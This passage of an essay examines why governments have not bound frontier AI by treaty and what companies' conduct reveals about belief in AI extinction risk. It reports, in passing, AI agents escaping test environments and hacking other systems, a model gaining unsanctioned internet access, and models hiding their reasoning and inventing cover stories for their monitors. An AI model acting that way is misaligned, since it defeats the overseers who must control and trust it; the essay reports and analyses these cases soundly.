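Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University and one of Hammitt's co-authors, thinks governments handle rare and extreme risks even worse than ordinary ones. He calls this the tragedy of the uncommons, after the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource such as a fishery each take too much and ruin it. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that, as CSER's summary of one of his lectures, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, points out, but people can't learn from their own extinction.

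In *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a talk to the OECD, Wiener (2010) gave several reasons for the neglect. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and governments often make risk policy in response to a shocking event, as Parliament did with dogs. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no such event. Wiener therefore expects the public to worry less than experts about extreme dangers that nobody remembers, though it tends to worry more than they do about unusual but memorable ones such as plane crashes.

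People also become numb to very large numbers of deaths. If they valued every life equally, their concern would rise in proportion to the death toll. Psychologists, including Slovic, have found that concern often rises more slowly and sometimes falls, so one named child can attract more help than a million strangers. Eight billion deaths may therefore seem little worse than one billion.

The threat of punishment is also weak, because extinction would leave nobody to sue the company responsible, investigate politicians or vote them out. Wiener adds that leaders get few short-term rewards for preventing something that voters never see.

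Wiener had used the phrase earlier, in *Book Reviews* (2005), when discussing Richard Posner's *Catastrophe*. Posner, a conservative judge known for scepticism about regulation, estimated the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. He counted 12 billion lives, half of them in future generations, and valued each at only $50,000, far below the $7 million that the American government used for health rules. Even at that low value, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth $6 trillion. At Hubinger's 10%, the expected loss would be $60 trillion, about half of what the world produces in a year.

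Only part of the theory fits AI. The argument about punishment applies fully, but Wiener was writing mainly about very unlikely events, and a 10% chance within a decade is not very unlikely. A politician in office today could expect to be alive during that decade. The public also doesn't seem to be ignoring the danger. In the 2023 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, American voters thought existential risks from AI were more likely than experts did, whereas Wiener would predict the opposite. Films about killer robots may have given people examples to recall, though Wiener also notes that Hollywood makes such disasters look silly.

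Governments do sometimes act on an extreme risk with no recent victims. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to change its path. But tracking asteroids is cheap and no industry opposes it. Congress had also seen what an impact could do in 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. Even so, NASA had found fewer than half of the asteroids by the deadline.

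In his review of Posner, Wiener also warns people who want governments to take every extreme risk seriously. The lower the probability they are willing to consider, the more catastrophes they can imagine, and a measure against one may cause another. For example, trying to deflect an asteroid could break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit us. Wiener wants governments to weigh such dangers against each other. For AI, that would mean asking, as Ben does, whether control makes things worse.

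Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, extended the idea to what he called the politics of apocalypse. If he is right, governments would tend to underreact to a real risk of extinction and pass strict laws only after something frightening had happened.

### What followed a real pandemic

COVID-19 was frightening. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, including deaths that occurred because hospitals were overwhelmed. People could easily recall examples of the danger, and politicians could still lose their jobs over it, so two of the main obstacles that Wiener describes were missing.

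Domestically, many governments acted within weeks of the first large outbreaks. They closed schools and borders and forbade people to leave their homes without a good reason. These were among the strictest peacetime controls in modern history, and they fit the proportionality claim well while the danger was visible.

Governments were much slower to bind each other. WHO members began work on a treaty in December 2021, missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. In committee, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States had announced that it was leaving the WHO and took no part in the final talks.

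The text is mild. Countries promise to strengthen disease surveillance and prepare their health systems. Drug companies that join a planned sharing scheme would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans, and sets up no inspectors or penalties.

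Countries could not sign even this agreement until they had negotiated an annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the benefits of research on them, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The annex was due in May 2026 at the earliest, so the agreement could not have taken effect until more than six years after the pandemic began. Members found it easier to amend their existing health regulations, which they did in 2024.

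Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 American states that had weakened the powers of public health officials by September 2021, while people were still dying of Covid-19. Many voters had come to resent the controls more than they feared the virus. MIRI expects a crisis or near miss with AI to create the political will for a treaty. It might, but that will may fade before negotiators reach an agreement.

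Pandemics are an imperfect test for AI. Governments can't license a virus, and much of the argument over the agreement was about who would pay for vaccines in poor countries. Preventing extinction from AI might instead mean stopping a few companies from building something, which is easier to write into a treaty. Still, millions of recent deaths, recognised by nearly every government, were not enough to produce treaty-backed control. Governments likewise controlled nuclear weapons quickly at home, but reached international agreements slowly, and those agreements were partial.

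### American licensing without a licensing law

President Trump signed an executive order on AI in early June 2026. According to Just Security, it set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and the operators of vital services could work together on software flaws, and a "voluntary framework" for the government to review frontier models. A leaked draft that Trump had declined to sign allowed 90 days for the review before release, according to commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The final order allows 30 days.

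The order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to a clause quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. On paper, it is milder than mandatory testing. The James Madison Institute notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already been letting a government centre test their models before release since 2024.

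Within days the government went much further. On 12 June, in a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, it told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, since American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Cody (2026) explains in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

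Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, discussed these "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Another case soon followed. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but didn't want this to become the long-term default.

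Critics on both sides of American politics now call the system licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases as proof that the order created an involuntary approval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the more left-wing Center for American Progress, reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that in October outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether a company in the scheme could share its models with other governments.

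The American system is heavy state control in practice, at least when the government chooses to use it, because a company may be unable to release a model without official agreement. But it lacks most of what makes a licensing system predictable. Congress hasn't passed a law authorizing it, and companies have no published standard to meet. Axios, in *Trump's shadow AI policy*, describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. The government can still get what it wants while companies prefer to cooperate, and Anthropic's three weeks offline gave them a good reason to.

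These interventions seem to have had little to do with extinction. The order deals with the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models, according to the Brennan Center (2026), and the letter to Anthropic was about who could use the models. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would be just as dangerous if all its users were American. The letter also let the company's American staff keep building more capable models. Trump brought in something close to licensing, but in September he called fears about AI safety a hoax, so he doesn't appear to believe in the danger that people most often cite to justify licensing.

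Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. That is a weakness if the aim is to keep hackers from using a model. It matters less if the aim is to prevent loss of control, because shutting down one dangerous project removes that project's risk even if others continue, unless they speed up to take its place.

### Europe, China and Britain

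The European Union set out its powers in a published law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies must also notify the Commission when they train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They don't need permission to train or release it, so the Act combines disclosure and mandatory testing with a power to intervene afterwards. A company that expects the Commission to take its model off the market may treat that power much like a licence requirement.

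Extinction risk is closer to the law's purposes in the EU than in the United States. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful models lists loss of control among the risks companies must assess, alongside cyberattacks, manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission has the least power during testing, when a company would be most likely to lose control of a new system.

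Germany is setting up an AI security institute. According to LawAI, the government's decision seems to refer mainly to the effects of advanced models on cybersecurity, though an official has since suggested a broader role for the institute. An institute that only tests models would be a mild measure.

China has had something close to licensing since August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must register with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment if their service could influence public opinion. In practice, they need approval before they launch. The rules require AI to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines the state. They don't cover models that companies develop but don't offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could need approval under them for a chatbot but not for a far more capable system that it kept to itself.

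Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, voiced concerns much closer to those of people who fear extinction. On 30 November 2026 he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still only a proposal, and what Burnham described is closer to disclosure and testing than to licensing. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

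### What governments have agreed with each other

States have negotiated at least one binding treaty on AI, but it isn't the kind that people who fear extinction want. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. Members must assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention leaves that decision to each country, doesn't limit the capability of models, and lets members exempt activities that protect national security.

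The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither can inspect a data centre or stop a training run. Trump rejected any international scheme in September 2026, so they are unlikely to get such powers soon.

In November 2024 President Biden of the United States and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement addressed one route to catastrophe, but it included no inspections or penalties and put no limits on how capable either country could make its AI. Salib's proposal for a mutual pace is meant to fill that gap.

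### Which control is still missing

The strictest measures of the past few years do not come from the leaders who speak most openly about losing control of AI.

| Measure | Degree of state control | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order and review of models (2026) | Voluntary on paper, close to licensing in practice | Cyberattacks, national security |
| US export controls on Anthropic (June 2026) | Temporary ban on use by foreigners, which took two models offline for everyone | National security |
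| Chinese rules for public AI services (2023) | Close to licensing before launch | Political content, public order |
| EU powers over general-purpose models (August 2026) | Disclosure and testing, with power to restrict sales | Many, including loss of control |
| Manchester Compact (proposed November 2026) | Shared principles, disclosure and checks | Human control of AI |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Duty to assess risks | Human rights and democracy |

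Officials' motives are hard to establish and may be mixed. Someone at the White House may have worried about extinction and found cybersecurity easier to explain to colleagues. The commentary on Trump's order called it a fairly major win for the officials most concerned with safety. Cybersecurity and loss of control may also overlap, since a model that can break into computers is better equipped to escape from the ones it runs on. But the measures concentrate on who can use a model and what they can do with it, as one would expect from governments worried about hackers, rivals or dissidents.

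The premise "there is no such control" is therefore much less accurate than it was in 2023. The United States and China can stop a company from releasing a frontier model, and the European Union nearly can. But no treaty binds states to license or halt frontier AI, with inspection and penalties, and no major AI power is known to require a company to get permission before training a more capable model. The Sanders bill would add that requirement in the United States, but Congress hasn't passed it. Under the measures in force, a company could obey every order about release and still train a system it couldn't control.

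## Inferring disbelief from inaction

No treaty limits frontier AI. Some people conclude from this that AI isn't dangerous, some that those who warn of extinction don't believe their own warnings, and some that society as a whole isn't taking the danger seriously. One of these conclusions could be true while another is false.

### What Trump, Vance and Carlson said

President Trump is the most powerful person to say that the risk isn't real. In September 2026 he called the fears a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president with a high IQ. TechSpot reports that he argued restrictions on American companies would only help China. He didn't argue that the danger must be unreal because no strict law exists. The lack of a law is partly his own doing, so citing it as evidence would count his opinion twice. The same is true of China's Foreign Ministry, which dismissed the fears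 in the same week. A treaty would need both governments, so their disbelief helps explain why there isn't one.

Trump's administration has also done more than his posts suggest. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either hacking or extinction could be the worry behind those steps, but an official who thought all AI safety concerns were invented would have little reason to take them.

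The science writer Philip Ball makes a more considered case against the danger in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry itself. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of argument on their book's website, in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. They point out that they and other researchers were giving the warning years before the companies existed, and that they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. They also argue that an executive's motives are not evidence of how a very intelligent machine would behave. That seems right, but it only removes a bad reason for disbelief. Their claim that the machines would be dangerous still needs its own support.

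On the All-In Podcast, Vice President Vance complained that AI developers were announcing that they had made Frankenstein and asking for world government as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, according to Times of Oman. He also told them to give businesses the tools to defend themselves against AI hacking.

Vance was accusing Amodei of inconsistency rather than lying, though many people heard this as an accusation of bad faith. In the same interview, he said that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest, and that Amodei's concern wasn't about regulatory capture, which is when companies shape rules to suit themselves. Vance was more suspicious of the industry as a whole. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The charge of inconsistency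 is no evidence that AI is safe. If anything, telling a company to stop building something is a stricter demand than asking Congress to regulate it.

Vance's demand has supporters on the left. The magazine Current Affairs put it in a headline, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* (2026), and asked why the public gives ruthless private companies so much power over the future. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, accuses the companies of disregarding public safety and suggests that Congress may need to act. These writers treat the companies' stated fear as an admission that they are endangering the public, rather than inferring from their conduct that the fear is fake.

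TIME's 2024 article on the Conditional AI Safety Treaty quotes the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who was puzzled that people could believe AI might extinguish or enslave the human race and still do nothing: "I don't know why we're sitting back and allowing this to happen". The article agrees that society has been "surprisingly passive", but suggests that people may have been passive because they saw no solution. If so, their inaction came from hopelessness rather than disbelief.

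Some officials have believed in the danger and lacked the power to do much about it. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Lina Khan, who in 2023 put the chance that AI kills everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent." She was then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can punish unfair business practices but can't require a licence to train a model.

### How much an absent treaty proves

The reverse inference treats inaction as evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives a way to weigh it. Evidence favours disbelief only to the extent that disbelief makes the evidence more likely. Suppose that when governments believe in a danger like this one, they still have no treaty 70% of the time, and that when they don't believe in it, they have none 95% of the time. Someone who starts out undecided should then put the probability of disbelief at

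0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

The missing treaty moves them only from 50% to about 58%. The table shows how the answer changes with the 70% figure.

| How often governments that believe in the danger still have no treaty | Probability of disbelief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 51% |

People who find the reverse inference obvious in effect assume the top row, where governments that see a grave danger nearly always agree to control it. The history of nuclear weapons and pandemics makes the lower rows much more plausible.

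Further years without a treaty also add little evidence of disbelief, because the same rivalry between the United States and China was present throughout 2024, 2025 and 2026. Treating the three years as independent evidence would wrongly raise the probability of disbelief to 71%.

A treaty would have been much stronger evidence of belief than its absence is of disbelief. On the same figures, governments adopt a treaty 30% of the time if they believe in the danger and 5% of the time if they don't, so a treaty would be six times as likely under belief. An undecided observer who saw one should put the probability of belief at 86%.

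The missing treaty is much weaker evidence that AI is safe than that governments don't believe in the danger, because governments could be wrong. Suppose they would come to believe in the danger half the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. They would then have no treaty 82.5% of the time if the danger were real and 87.5% of the time if it weren't. The undecided observer's confidence that there is no danger should therefore rise only from 50% to about 51%. A critic could assume that governments are better judges of AI than this, but would then need to explain why anyone should trust their judgment.

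The lack of a treaty is even weaker evidence about Hubinger's beliefs, because he can't sign one. We have to judge whether people like him mean what they say by looking at things they and their employers control.

### Why a believer might carry on

When industry figures signed a warning about extinction from AI, PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* asked why they didn't "just stop", which it called a pretty obvious question. PC Gamer anticipated the usual answer, that someone less careful would carry on if they did, but suspected that the warning was also strategic.

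The simplest answer is that a company would achieve little by stopping alone. If five companies together create a 10% risk of extinction and one of them closes, the others might hire its staff and take its customers, so that the risk falls only to 9.8%. If all five close, it might fall to 1%. Each chief executive could then truthfully say that leaving would make little difference, although together they are responsible for 9 percentage points of the risk. Governments face the same problem with each other, which is why the treaty advocates want inspections.

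On those figures, though, the "little difference" a company would make by closing is 16 million lives saved in expectation. Its profits could hardly justify losing those lives, so a believer who stays in the race needs the stronger claim that their company makes the outcome safer than it would be without them.

Amodei does make that claim. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company pushes its competitors to become more careful. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has lowered the risk depends on which effect is larger,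 and outsiders have no good way to measure either.

Some researchers want to be first because, as Goedecke explains in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, they expect the first self-improving AI to pull so far ahead that it can stop everyone else from building one. A researcher who holds that view and thinks they can build a friendly superintelligence may feel obliged to do so before someone builds a hostile one. Fear of AI doesn't always drive people out of the industry. Goedecke mentions that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined OpenAI while warning of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

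Hope is the other common reason. Amodei writes in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People can sincerely believe that a technology might save their family and might kill everyone, whether or not the hope justifies the risk. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that prevented half of all deaths for a decade would save around 300 million lives, whereas a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. The benefits would outweigh that risk only if they lasted for decades or could not be obtained by a slower, safer route.

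### Rules that would bind rivals too

These replies may excuse a company for not stopping alone, but not for fighting a law that would also stop its competitors, since under such a law they couldn't carry on without it. So a company's lobbying is better evidence of what it believes than its decision to keep building.

The test has exceptions. An American law doesn't bind a laboratory in China, and a company might think a particular bill would backfire. The first exception is narrower than it looks. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and would have less advanced algorithms to steal. The second is limited too, because a company that dislikes one bill can propose a better one.

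Supporting regulation doesn't prove that someone sincerely believes in the risk either, because an established company may welcome rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Support is most convincing when the rules would greatly disadvantage the supporter.

California's SB 1047 was an early test. The 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it covered any company doing business in the state. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. That argument would be more persuasive if a comparable federal bill had been close to passing. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

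The evidence from political spending is also mixed. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI and started with more than $100 million. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is evidence more about his views than about his colleagues'.

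The most awkward case for Anthropic came in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

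A threshold of fifty casualties is low for anyone worried about extinction, but requiring the harm to be "imminent" makes the test hard to meet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

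Hashim judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim thinks it has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

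The bill would have bound every frontier company, so the race can't explain its weak points. Hashim suggests instead that Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had already singled it out. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. After the events of June, that fear is understandable. A sincere believer could also share Patel's worry about giving officials a loaded weapon, but it is harder to see why such a believer would want to stop state courts from acting.

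Anthropic defended the bill by saying that it did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, saying that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay, were too new to have been turned into legal text. Mowshowitz replies that a company shows what it would settle for when it circulates a bill.

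Amodei went further in a long post on X, reprinted in the Chinese news report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (凤凰网科技, 7 December 2026). He conceded that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the document as something like a finished bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad. He promised that the company would support the binding rules proposed in his November essay, including waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement and powers to delay or block a dangerous model. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed.

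Critics can check Anthropic's actions against those commitments. If bills with these measures reach Congress and Anthropic's lobbyists work to weaken them, the company won't be able to blame its competitors. Critics can judge the competitors in the same way. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the September essay, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals for binding law were poorly received outside Anthropic.

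### Pauses, sales pitches and worried staff

OpenAI has shown that a company can briefly pause AI work on its own. Axios reported that it halted some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed with the models cut off from the live internet.

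An eleven-day pause sets back a company in a race, so OpenAI evidently took some risk seriously. But a company that feared only lawsuits and another hacking scandal would also have had good reason to pause. The pauses are therefore fair evidence that OpenAI worries about losing control of its models, but weak evidence that it worries about extinction.

The warnings are similarly ambiguous. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that they can advertise the technology as extraordinarily powerful. An executive who believes the warning and one who only wants to impress investors might give the same speech, so the speech is weak evidence of what the executive believes.

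Statements made before there was anything to sell are better evidence of what people believe. In 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with his 2023 testimony to Congress, where he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but not extinction. If he had been using extinction to advertise, a televised hearing would have been a good place to mention it. Goedecke traces the belief back further, to papers Yudkowsky was publishing by 2008, and thinks people with such a long record deserve to be treated as sincere. Goedecke himself finds the scenario too silly to believe, which makes him a fairly good witness to their honesty.

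Employees' private statements are also hard to explain as marketing. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills that advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented cover stories for the humans monitoring them.

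Anonymous sources may be more worried than colleagues who didn't talk to a reporter, and a model can be unsafe to release without being able to kill everyone. Still, employees who hold shares have little to gain by telling the press that their employer's best products may never be safe to sell.

The same employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, so a company's conduct doesn't show what everyone in it believes. Anthropic told Mills that it may hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Karpf thought Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since gone public, so Karpf was right that Amodei wouldn't delay the sale.

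### The argument from violence

Some people set a much more extreme test of belief. Goedecke reports that a common reaction to Coxon's resignation was that researchers who really thought AI might kill everyone would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

This fails first because violence wouldn't work. Nobody could destroy every data centre in the world, as Goedecke points out, and companies would rebuild the ones they lost. An attack would turn the public against everyone who shares the attacker's fears, and would give governments a reason to guard the projects more closely and let fewer outsiders see them. In the terms used earlier, p0 − p1 would be close to zero and might well be negative. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly against governments and occupiers, and found that 53% of the non-violent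 ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. A campaign against a technology is different, but it depends even more on persuading people.

Violence would also be wrong even if someone expected it to help. Most moral traditions forbid killing or endangering innocent people for a good end, and hardly any allow a private person to do so because of a disputed forecast. A person who says that companies have no right to risk other people's lives would contradict themselves by risking the lives of security guards and engineers. Yudkowsky's support for strikes on data centres is consistent with this, because he means strikes by governments to enforce an international agreement, and someone can similarly support a police force and oppose vigilantes.

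People who infer from a lack of violence that someone doesn't believe in AI extinction risk would not apply the same test to other beliefs. Many people think abortion is murder, or that climate change will kill millions, and almost none of them attack anyone, yet we don't conclude that they are pretending. If 999 in 1,000 sincere believers would never turn to violence, then learning that someone is peaceful gives us almost no evidence about whether they believe.

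### What interest rates might reveal

A gentler version of the same test looks at money. If the world may end within ten years, saving for old age makes less sense, and people who believed this would save less and borrow more. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish turned this into an argument about markets in *AGI and the EMH*, an essay of January 2023. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.)

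Share prices are a poor guide to extinction, because shares, bonds and cash would all be equally worthless afterwards. An investor who fears extinction has no reason to prefer one to another. The fear should affect the choice between investing and spending now, and so the interest rate that borrowers must offer. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

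r = ρ + h + γg

Here ρ is people's ordinary impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The prospect of AI killing everyone raises h and the prospect of AI making everyone rich raises g, so either should push interest rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real rates were low and concluded that markets expected neither outcome in the next 30 years.

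The formula also shows how much a given belief should matter. The table spreads each ten-year risk evenly over the decade.

| Risk of extinction within ten years | Increase in the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points |
| 47.5% | 6.4 percentage points |
| 95% | 30 percentage points |

No rich country has real interest rates near 30%, so investors as a whole don't share the most extreme estimates. It is much harder to rule out that they share Hubinger's 10% estimate. American long-term real rates rose by about one percentage point between early 2023 and late 2025, roughly what his figure would imply, but government borrowing and central bank policy are more ordinary explanations.

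In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, that means investors either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Growing fear of extinction would have raised yields instead. But other news also reached the market in those weeks, and people who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes yields down.

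Critics also doubt that investors who foresee a catastrophe can profit from it, since nobody collects winnings after extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that such investors could borrow and spend now, or bet on rising interest rates and collect when other people become afraid. Both strategies require lenders or clients who are willing to wait, possibly for years. Even in a perfectly efficient market, prices would only reflect what investors believe, and bond traders don't obviously know more than alignment researchers about whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

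### The companies' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

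In their suit, the nonprofits take the leaders' warnings seriously and ask a court to act on them, whereas Vance and the writers who suspect a sales pitch question whether the leaders mean what they say. If the leaders meant the warnings, the companies are knowingly exposing the public to a terrible risk, and if they didn't, the companies have misled customers and investors. The companies' best response is to argue, as Amodei already has, that the danger is real but careful developers reduce it.

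Even if the court accepts that the leaders meant their warnings, the nonprofits would have to show that halting five American developers would make the public safer, which depends partly on who would build the technology instead.

The suit could make it harder in future to tell what executives believe. If a public warning can help an opponent win an injunction, company lawyers will advise executives not to give one, and an executive who says nothing about extinction may just be following that advice.
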